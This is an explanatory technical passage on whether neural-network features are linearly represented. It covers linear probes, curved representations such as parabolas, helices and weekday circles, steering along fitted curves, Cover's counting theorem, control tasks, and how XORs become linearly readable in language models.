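Reverse R² is 0.79 for values between −1 and 1 and 0.04 for values between −10 and 10, while forward R² is 1 in both cases. The drop depends on the range being centred on zero. For values between 0 and 10, t² rises with t and reverse R² is 0.94, so a curved representation can still score high. Unrelated variation also lowers the score, as in the cat network, so a low score doesn't prove that the representation is curved. For the parabola, adding t² to the reverse regression distinguishes the two explanations. The score rises to 1 if the rest of the variance comes from the parabola, and changes little if it comes from something unrelated.

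A linear probe can also succeed on curves other than the parabola. *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) includes a coil whose first two coordinates spiral inward while the third is 0.2θ, so a linear probe can recover θ by multiplying the third coordinate by five. The paper studies autoencoders, which compress data into a few numbers with an encoder and rebuild it with a decoder. It proves that a linear encoder is enough for perfect reconstruction with a nonlinear decoder if some linear projection gives every point on the curve a different value. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) finds that a linear decoder can reconstruct the data perfectly only if the data lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than the compressed code.

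This is the same asymmetry in another field, since encoding resembles the forward regression and decoding the reverse one. A linear probe needs slightly more than a linear encoder does, because the projection has to be proportional to the label, up to a constant, as well as different at every point. On the half circle, sin θ takes a different value at every angle, so an arcsine would recover θ exactly, but the linear probe reaches only 0.986.

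One might think that a network has no reason to bend a feature it could store on a straight line. Modell and colleagues suggest one, which is that a bent representation lets the next layer compute more functions of the feature in a single linear step. With t alone, a linear classifier can only check whether t is above or below a cutoff. With (t, t²), it can also check whether t lies between 2 and 4, by testing whether

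6h₁ − h₂ − 8

is positive, since this expression equals 1 − (t − 3)² on the curve. Elhage and colleagues used the next layer's weighted sums to argue for linear features. If a network needs several functions of one quantity, the same consideration favours a curve. Modell and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis, but it at least shows that efficient linear readout and a straight representation are different things.

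The difference matters when someone tries to change t. Adding δ along the probe direction moves the activation from (t, t²) to (t + δ, t²). The point on the parabola for t + δ is (t + δ, t² + 2tδ + δ²), so the edited activation misses the curve by

2tδ + δ².

At t = 3 and δ = 1, the edit produces (4, 9), whereas the network's activation for t = 4 is (4, 16). The probe outputs 4, as intended, so its output doesn't reveal the problem. But the detector for values between 2 and 4 now outputs 7, although it can never exceed 1 on a real input. A later layer would behave as if t were 4 if it used only the first coordinate, and as if t were still 3 if it used only the second.

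The miss grows with t even if δ stays the same, because the curve gets steeper. Near t, the encoding direction is (1, 2t), so its cosine with the probe direction is 1/√(1 + 4t²), the formula from the contamination example with k = 2t. At t = 3, the angle is 81 degrees. Leaving the curve can matter in trained networks too. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, for example, moving along straight paths between valid activations garbled the output of a model trained to predict images of a car on a hill.

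### How far the analogy goes

The angle probe behaves roughly like a straight line fitted to a curve. It is accurate over a limited range of angles, becomes less accurate as that range grows, and fails when extended too far. Its success is therefore evidence about the range it was fitted to.

A linear probe differs from a tangent approximation because it is fitted to the whole dataset, whereas a tangent depends only on the curve near one point. At θ = 0, the tangent approximation estimates θ as sin θ, a multiplier of 1, whatever range of angles the data covers. The probe's multiplier rises from 1.06 on a quarter circle to 1.27 on a half circle and 2 on the full circle, even though the network hasn't changed. On the half circle, the tangent approximation would score 0.94, below the probe's 0.986, because the probe gives up some accuracy in the middle to be more accurate at the ends.

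A probe's direction can therefore be a compromise that doesn't exactly fit any part of the representation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) describes a similar compromise with steering vectors. When the researchers divided one dataset's activations into clusters and computed a steering vector for each, the vectors pointed in different directions.

The analogy doesn't fit the parabola. The parabola's probe reads t exactly, so there is no approximation error to grow and no range beyond which the readout fails. So not every linear probe is a local approximation. A probe can approximate a feature well, or read it exactly, even when a straight line describes the representation poorly, so the probe's success doesn't show that the activations lie along a line.

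### Does the parabola count against the hypothesis?

Whether (t, t²) is a counterexample to the LRH depends on which version of the hypothesis one holds.

| Version of the claim | Does (t, t²) satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe reads t within a stated error | Yes, with no error on any dataset |
| Changing t by a fixed amount always moves h the same way | No, the step from t to t + 1 is (1, 2t + 1) |
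| h is a weighted sum of feature directions, with t as the only feature | No |
| h is a weighted sum of feature directions, with t and t² as features | Yes, h = t(1, 0) + t²(0, 1) |
| t accounts for most of the variance in h | It depends on the range: 94% for values from 0 to 10, but 4% from −10 to 10 |

The first row is the formation clause from Lee and colleagues. A curved representation can also satisfy their use clause, because that clause allows any specified change to the activation. A change that moves (t, t²) along the parabola would qualify, even though adding the same vector to every activation can't produce it.

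Lee and colleagues' survey lists circular representations of weekdays among the counterexamples to the strong LRH, which is in some tension with their own formation clause. If the feature is the day's name and the loss is the error rate, the seven-day circle satisfies that clause, because the softmax probe classifies every day correctly.

The second row corresponds to the subspace reading of Park and colleagues, extended from concepts with two values to a number. If t has only two values, the parabola reduces to two points, which always lie on a line.

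Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) into two claims, that features lie along one-dimensional lines and that activations are sums of features. They dispute only the first, and they describe the circular features they found as linear in the sense that each lies within a low-dimensional subspace. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. If t varies continuously over an interval, the parabola is irreducible, because one coordinate always constrains the other. The parabola therefore contradicts the first claim but not the second. Modell also considers curved manifolds compatible with the LRH.

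Whether the parabola (t, t²) satisfies the scaling rule that Olah set out for Anthropic depends on what t is. If t is an intensity, such as how happy a text is, the parabola breaks the rule, because doubling t gives (2t, 4t²) instead of (2t, 2t²). If t is a value, such as a year, and the network stores that value's intensity separately, the parabola can satisfy the rule everywhere except at t = 0, where the vector is zero and scaling has no effect.

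The real disagreement, over the third and fourth rows, is whether t² can count as a feature of its own. Garg and colleagues accept any function from texts to numbers as a feature, so by their definition it can. Treating t² as a feature is sometimes natural. If t is a car's speed, for example, t² is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, which a network might well need. But if t is a year, t² is not a property anyone would otherwise have thought of.

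If defenders of the hypothesis admit such features freely, they can explain away every counterexample, because any activation is a weighted sum of the coordinate directions and the coordinates themselves can count as features. The hypothesis would then be trivially true of all networks. Smith takes a similar view in the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He writes that one might restate multidimensional features in the strong hypothesis's terms "by adding a lot of epicycles", but that he would count them as evidence against independent one-dimensional features. That seems right for the year but less clear for the car.

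A geometric test would avoid some of this argument about definitions. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that if a feature is a direction that scales up and down, changing its intensity moves the activation along the line that joins it to the origin. In that case, the activation vector lies in the tangent space, the set of directions along the manifold at that point. On a circle centred on the origin, the tangent is always perpendicular to the activation, so the activation's projection onto it is zero.

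The parabola nearly passes this test. The share of the activation's squared length along the tangent is (1 + 2t²)² / ((1 + 4t²)(1 + t²)), which is always at least 8/9, or about 89%. Mackey and colleagues call their measure a heuristic and warn that it may not detect every curved manifold. It also depends on where the origin is, so a parabola that nearly passes in one position can fail in another.

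## Curved representations found in trained models

Researchers have found curved representations in several trained language models, often where a linear probe also works well. The closest match to the invented half circle, which had a forward R² of 0.986, comes from a study of line breaks that Anthropic first published in 2025.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, without the visual length of each line. To place a break correctly, it has to track the number of characters in the current line. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985.

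To find the shape of the representation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. They then found the principal components of these 150 points, which are the directions along which the points vary most. Six components were needed to account for 95% of the variation, whereas one would account for nearly all of it if the model stored the count along a straight line. The points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components.

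Interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the researchers took a text whose last line had reached 42 characters and, in these six dimensions only, replaced the activation with the average for a different character count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

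Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would serve the model badly. One is resolution. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a line, the model would need either very long activations for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring ones. The other is that the model has to compare the count i with the line width k. It does this in an attention head, a component that compares vectors from different tokens using dot products. If the model stored both numbers as lengths along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to ik, which grows with either number and doesn't indicate when they are close. If it stores them as angles θᵢ and θₖ, the head can rotate one of them by a small amount ε, and the dot product becomes

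cos(θₖ − θᵢ − ε),

which is largest when the count is just short of the width. The researchers found heads that do roughly this. The vectors for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25 before the head transforms them and nearly 1 afterwards, with the best match slightly below the line width. This supports the suggestion from Modell and colleagues that bending a representation can make it more useful to later layers.

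The representation behind the final decision is closer to linear than the strongly curved one used at another stage of the same task. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" predicts real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

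### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places and of things with known dates through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from the activation at the last token of each name. The linear probes scored high, and small nonlinear probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the representations were linear, but it shows only that a linear readout suffices.

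Modell reanalyzed their data without fixing the year as the label, searching instead for smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activation's components can predict. If the activations for different years lay along a straight line, there would be only one such function, apart from rescaled and shifted copies. Using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, Modell fitted several distinct functions at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, and together they describe a curve. A linear probe can still read the year from a curve if the year is close to a weighted sum of those functions, so the two results are compatible.

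### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found their circles without using labels. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, then examined the activations that each group could rebuild by itself. In three of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a small language model, the activations for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

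"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use these circles by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. The paper trains a linear probe to output the cosine and sine of the day's position on the circle. It then overwrites those two values with another day's position and sets the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2, however, answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly despite having a weekday circle, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

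The experiment also compared the probe's plane with the one from the dictionary. At layer 8 of Mistral, overwriting the position in the probe's plane produced average log-odds of 2.58 in favour of the new answer over the original one, and doing the same in the dictionary's plane produced 2.01. When the researchers used the same two planes at layer 6, the probe's plane produced log-odds of about zero, while the dictionary's plane produced 2.32. One possible explanation is that the trained probe relied on cancelling unrelated variation at layer 8, as in the contamination example, and that this variation was different at layer 6.

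It is less clear that the weekday representation is a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found only a small shift of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, in a direction associated with "early" or "late", changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

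Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. After they subtracted the shift that the preceding text causes in all seven days alike, the activations clustered around seven points, with few in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This weakens the evidence for a continuous curve but not the evidence against a single line, because seven points arranged in a circle don't lie on one line. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are especially likely to have separate states, so the result may not carry over to quantities such as colour.

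### Numbers in addition and comparison

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a shape with both straight and circular parts. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, concentrating on GPT-J. Across the numbers from 0 to 360, its activations contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rises roughly in proportion to the number. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a generalized helix,

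h(a) = c₀a + Σ [c_T cos(2πa/T) + s_T sin(2πa/T)],

where c₀, c_T and s_T are vectors and the sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A linear probe can read a from this formula as long as c₀ is not a combination of the other vectors, just as it could read the coil in the previous section. The range still matters, because the first principal component jumps sharply at 100 when three-digit numbers are included.

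To find out which parts of the activation matter, they ran the model on an addition problem, then replaced the first number's activation with one taken from, or fitted to, a different number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer that the new number implied. The same procedure worked for other kinds of arithmetic:

| What replaced the activation | a + b | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
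|---|---|---|---|
| The other number's full activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Its first nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| The fitted circles without the straight part | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| A fitted polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix preserves most of the effect, and removing the linear term reduces it by only 0.38. The model can therefore add almost as well without the term that makes the number easiest to read with a linear probe, partly because the circle with period 100 also distinguishes all the numbers from 0 to 99. For division and multiplication, the helix does worse than the principal components, so the activations must contain useful structure that the formula misses.

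The straight part matters much more in a different task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers is larger. The activations for the numbers again lie on a curve, but a single direction at layer 13 was enough to control the comparison. At the second number's position, the model adds in information about the first, giving

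x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ say how far along them each number lies. Replacing the components along these two directions, in an activation with 3,584 dimensions, changed which number the model picked.

This is good evidence for linearity, since a model can work with one direction without using most of a curve. It makes sense that comparison and addition would differ, because size has a simple order whereas the last digit of a sum repeats every ten. Hindupur and colleagues caution that they showed these directions are sufficient but did not show they are necessary, so the model may have other ways to compare numbers that their experiments didn't block.

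### A model's estimate of a mean

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that is not given in the text. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a complete predicted distribution, and the researchers could check the mean and width of that distribution after every intervention.

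The activations trace a smooth curve with substantial bends when σ is fixed at 100 and μ varies from 300 to 700. They trace a second curve, at right angles to the first, when μ is fixed at 500 and σ varies from 20 to 200. Activations in several other Llama, LFM and OLMo models form similar shapes.

Nothing in the task requires the first curve to bend. Under a normal distribution, the log-probability of a number x is

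μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²),

plus a term that is the same for every x. In the formula for the final layer that Park and colleagues used, the log-probability of x is λ·γ(x), again up to a shared term. If σ is fixed, only μx/σ² changes with the mean, and it changes in proportion to μ. The model could therefore produce all these distributions by moving λ along a straight line, provided the word vectors γ(x) rise steadily with x in some direction. This ignores the rescaling that Llama applies to activations just before the final step, but it suggests that the curvature is a discovery about the model rather than a consequence of the task.

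Linear probes nevertheless recover the mean well. The researchers chose nine means, spaced 50 apart, and trained a softmax probe with one weight vector for each. Its held-out accuracy rose from 87% at layer 0 to 99% at layer 15, compared with 11% for guessing. They treat the nine vectors as local probes that together cover the curve. Neighbouring means have similar weight vectors, and interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400 approximates the one for 350 well. The probes therefore behave like samples from a single weight vector w(μ) that rotates gradually as the mean changes.

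Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 and tested it on other pairs. It transferred only to nearby pairs, which they interpret as a sign of curvature. However, a straight representation could give the same result, because if the probe's threshold stays between 300 and 350, means of 600 and 650 both fall on the same side of it and accuracy is 50%. Separating the two explanations would require refitting the threshold for each pair while keeping the direction fixed.

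Their steering experiments are stronger evidence. Starting from last-layer activations for a mean of 300, they tried to make the model predict numbers with a mean of 500, without changing the standard deviation of 100.

- They added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The predicted mean reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide.
- They moved along the difference between the probe's weight vectors for 700 and 300, and this also distorted the distribution.
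- They moved along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the means in between. The predictions stayed close to the intended shape.
- They used the gradual turning of the local probes to choose a path. This kept the width about right, but only for means between 300 and 500.

If the representation were the straight line described above, using the first method to go halfway from the activation for 300 to the one for 700 would have given a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The extra width therefore suggests that the real path bends. It also shows that a probe can be 99% accurate even when the steering direction is poor, whether that direction comes from class averages or from the probe's own weights.

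The model also makes wide predictions without steering. In another experiment, the numbers in the list abruptly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight-line steering may therefore produce something like the model's response to conflicting evidence, but it fails at the goal of changing only the mean.

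In a last test, the researchers checked whether features add up, which the weekday circles didn't call into question. They tried to predict the average activation for each combination of μ and σ by adding a part that depends only on μ to a part that depends only on σ, but the predictions missed the actual averages. Because μ and σ appear as a ratio in the term μx/σ², even a perfectly flat representation at the final layer would split into parts for μ/σ² and 1/σ², not into a μ part and a σ part. As with t and t², whether this result is a counterexample to the claim that activations are sums of features depends on which quantities count as features.

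### Steering along fitted curves

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight lines and along curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged its layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving an activation in a straight line between two distant answers made probability jump between answers that weren't neighbours, while moving it along the curve took the most probable answer through the intermediate ones in order.

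To quantify this, they fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and measured how far each steered output was from it. Outputs from curved steering were about 2.8 times closer on average than those from straight-line steering. Part of this advantage is expected from the method, because a curved path from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, where the model should produce ordinary outputs.

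In the reverse experiment, which is more informative, the researchers chose a path through ordinary outputs and used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations it found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. For ages, the R² was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the straight path. The curve matched the activations better in both cases, but the match for ages was far from complete.

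The result also depends on the layer. Layer 28 is close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues instead moved activations around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing rapidly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's answer in their language tasks is the concept itself, and that it is not yet known whether abstract concepts such as sycophancy have a geometry that can be used for steering.

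### Testing for linearity without choosing a feature

Most of these studies started from a quantity that researchers could name and vary. Mackey and colleagues instead use the local geometry around an activation to try to estimate which parts of it are linearly encoded. They split each activation into a part that lies along the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. By the argument in the previous section, features that scale up and down along a direction should end up in the tangent part, and circles centred on the origin should end up in the perpendicular part.

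They first tried this on a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using circles, and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. Keeping only the tangent part of the activations preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but badly damaged the list. This was an easy case because the network had 16 dimensions, enough to store everything without superposition.

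The results for language models were mixed. To see what each part contained, the researchers used the J-lens, a linear map that estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better readings than the whole activation on five of six sets of tests and equally good ones on the sixth. The tangent part also did well on several sets in OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B. On arithmetic, however, the perpendicular part gave better readings than the whole activation in OLMo, while in LLaMA each part alone did worse than the whole.

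Mackey and colleagues conclude that linear components account for most of the interpretable content. But the J-lens may bias the result towards that conclusion, because it is linear and averages the model's responses over many inputs. If moving along a curve has different effects at different points, averaging could cancel them out. The experiment therefore shows that the content found with a linear tool is mostly linear, but not that the curved content matters little in the model's computation.

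### A linear hypothesis with more dimensions

A defender of linearity can accept nearly all of these findings. A circle lies in a plane, so two weighted sums of the activation, one for the cosine and one for the sine, are enough to locate any point on it. Engels and colleagues build this into a revised hypothesis, in which an activation has the form

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each feature fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into its own low-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to those of the other features. For a weekday, fᵢ would be (cos θ, sin θ). For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, fᵢ would have about six entries.

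This version of the hypothesis keeps much of the original's appeal. Features still add up, and researchers can still find the subspaces with linear probes. They can also delete or replace one feature without disturbing the rest, as in the line-break experiments. Engels and colleagues consider this version stricter than the original, which allowed cos θ and sin θ to count as separate features even though each constrains the other.

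But the revised hypothesis is weaker than the original. Any 150 points fit exactly into 149 dimensions, whatever shape they form, so saying that the character counts lie in some linear subspace means little. The substantive finding is that six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A testable version therefore needs a limit on how many dimensions a feature may have, and there is no agreed limit. It also needs a rule for when two properties count as one feature. If the representations of μ and σ don't combine by addition, for example, a defender of the hypothesis can treat the pair as a single feature that occupies a curved surface.

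The revised hypothesis also doesn't restrict the shape a feature forms inside its subspace. A full circle, seven separate points and a parabola all satisfy it, although they require different interventions.

Finally, it drops the assumption that changing a feature means adding a fixed vector. On the idealized weekday circle, "one day later" has no single direction. The vector that moves Monday forward to Tuesday would move Friday back to roughly Thursday, so steering the feature requires knowing where the activation starts.

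## Why high-dimensional activations make linear readout easy

Most of the invented networks so far had two or three dimensions, but a probe on a language model usually combines thousands of activation entries. With that many dimensions, a linear probe has enough weights to fit labels unrelated to the activations, though testing it on held-out data reveals this problem. The activations can also contain many nonlinear functions of the input, which can make a property linearly readable on new data even if the network learned nothing about that property in training.

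### Fitting arbitrary labels

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points yes or no. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a linear classifier can reproduce. Suppose the points have d coordinates and are in general position, which means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. A linear classifier without an offset can then reproduce exactly

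C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

labellings.

The proof adds points one at a time. Take a labelling of N points that the classifier can reproduce, and add another point. If one of the boundaries that separate the yeses from the noes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

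C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

An offset acts like one extra dimension, so for the four cat texts, which are points in a plane, the count is C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing labellings are "cats or happy, but not both" and its opposite. For the seven weekdays on a circle, the count is C(7, 3) = 44, which is the 42 from earlier plus the two labellings in which every day gets the same label.

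If N is at most d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and the classifier can reproduce all 2ᴺ labellings. If N = 2d, it can reproduce exactly half. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe could fit any labels assigned to 4,096 texts, even labels chosen by coin flips. With 8,192 texts, it could still fit half of all possible labellings. The share drops abruptly around that point. Orhan (2014) derives an approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* that gives a share of about 98% for 8,000 texts and 1% for 8,400. Real activations may lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions, which would reduce the number of texts a probe could fit this way, but perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples would still not be evidence that the model represents the labelled property linearly.

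Cover also calculated the probability that a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries that fit the training data classify it as a yes and others as a no. For a randomly chosen separable labelling, this probability is C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d). With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 98% for 8,192 training points and still about 11% for 40,960.

Cover's calculation leaves out two things that help real probes. Examples of a class tend to cluster, and training tends to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Accuracy on held-out data shows whether these help in a given case. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin flips will be right about half the time on new texts, however well it fitted the training texts.

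### Random labels that survive held-out testing

Held-out data is a weaker safeguard against memorization when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Most words in a new sentence also appear in the training data, so a probe for parts of speech could memorize that "letter" is a noun without using anything the network computed about grammar.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. If "letter" was assigned the adverb tag, the correct label for it was always adverb. The tags carry no linguistic information, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognizing words it has seen before. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the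 control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe outperforms the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the task with random tags, which is a good argument for linear probes. But the linear probe still gets 71% of the random tags right, so it can also memorize a great deal.

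Hewitt and Liang then replaced ELMo's context-processing layers with an untrained network. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the probe on ELMo, which suggests that it relied more on recognizing words.

Their description of control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn is too strong. The same kind of linear probe got 65% of the random tags right on ELMo's second layer and 76% on the untrained network, so the score also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached the same conclusion from the opposite result, a substantial drop in control accuracy on a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real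 language and may make the control task trivial.

Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, although its layers had learned nothing about how words fit together. High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe succeeded by memorizing words, but it doesn't show how the property became readable.

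### How XOR becomes linear

One way is for the network to compute combinations of its features. Write a for "about cats" and b for "happy", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The label "cats or happy, but not both", which defeated every linear probe earlier, is called the exclusive or, or XOR, of a and b. If the network also has a coordinate for the product ab, a weighted sum is enough:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
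|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This readout will be correct on every new text, because every text belongs to one of the four rows. A network might compute the product for a different reason, such as detecting happy texts about cats, and XOR would become readable as a side effect.

The network doesn't even need to compute the product. Take a unit with arbitrary weights,

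r = max(0, 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4),

which outputs 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.4 for the four rows in order. The sum (5/3)a + b − (20/3)r is again 0, 1, 1 and 0. Nearly any nonlinear unit that depends on both features would do. What matters is how far the output for a text with both features differs from the output one would get by adding up the effects of each. Here the difference is 0.3. With a smaller difference, the probe needs a larger weight on r, which makes it more sensitive to noise.

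Twelve yes-or-no features have 4,096 possible combinations. If a network stored all 4,095 products of one or more of these features, a linear probe could read any yes-or-no function of the 12. Those products would fit into the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 dimensions.

### XORs in a language model

People disputed whether real models do anything like this until an interpretability researcher who thought the idea absurd tested it on LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were true and false statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". The researcher trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the full stop ending each statement. The probes could recover who was speaking and whether the statement was negated. They could also recover the XOR of the two, which is true when either Alice is speaking or the statement is negated,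 but not both, although it is hard to imagine why a model would need this information. For every pair of features in the experiment, the XOR probe had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements.

The researcher had a good reason to expect otherwise, because a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. On Alice's statements, the truth of a statement and the XOR of truth with "Bob is speaking" are the same label, so if the activations have a direction for each, the probe should pick up both. On Bob's statements the two labels are opposites, so the probe should then fail.

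The two findings are compatible if the model stores XORs more weakly than ordinary features. Suppose activations sit at s or −s along the truth direction and at t or −t along a perpendicular XOR direction. A probe trained on Alice alone has weights proportional to s and t. Its output for a true statement is then proportional to s² + t² for Alice and s² − t² for Bob. If s and t are equal, the output for Bob is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t is half of s, the output for Bob is 60% as large as for Alice and has the right sign. The researcher found some support for this. Negation and speaker appeared along the first and third principal components, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward.

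There are several explanations of why the XORs are there at all:

- High-dimensional activations may contain them by chance. The researcher rejected this after repeating the experiment with the model's weights shuffled.
- The model may compute many useful features that depend partly on a and b occurring together, as "is Michael Jordan" depends on a first name and a surname. A probe could combine faint traces of these. The researcher thought this the likeliest explanation, though not a satisfying one.
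- The model may represent a slightly differently when b is present, because the components that compute the two features interfere with each other. That difference plays the role of the product ab.
- The model may compute many combinations early because it can't yet tell which ones later layers will need.

If chance or interference explains why the XOR is linearly readable, the XOR has no function in the model. A probe for it still succeeds, and it would satisfy the formation clause that Lee and colleagues propose.

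We can't conclude that models linearly encode every XOR. Another researcher, using a different model, got at most 75% accuracy for the XOR of a speaker's name and the sentiment of a product review, compared with over 90% for each feature separately. A probe that reads "a or b" is right in three of the four rows of the table, so 75% is not evidence of XOR. A theorem by Forster also implies that making the XORs of all subsets of n features linearly readable takes about 2 to the power n/2 dimensions, so 4,096 dimensions are too few for 25 features that can occur in any combination.

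### Random features

Chance did not explain why linear probes can read XORs from LLaMA's activations, but it does explain why they can read a large class of smoother properties. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read such properties from random features if there are enough features.

Suppose each entry of the activation is a function ψ of the input, drawn independently at random from some distribution, with values between −K and K. Suppose also that the property z is a weighted average over all the functions in the distribution,

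z(x) = E[β ψ(x)],

where β is the weight for each function and the average of β² is at most R². A probe can't use every function in the distribution, but it can average the d functions that the network happens to contain, with the same weights. As with an opinion poll, the sample average is close to the true one if the sample is large. Its mean squared error is at most K²R²/d in expectation. For k properties the errors add up to at most kK²R²/d, and by Markov's inequality the total stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

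d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

With one property, K = 1 and R = 2, about 4,000 random features are enough to bring the error below 0.01 with 90% probability, even if no part of the network is trained.

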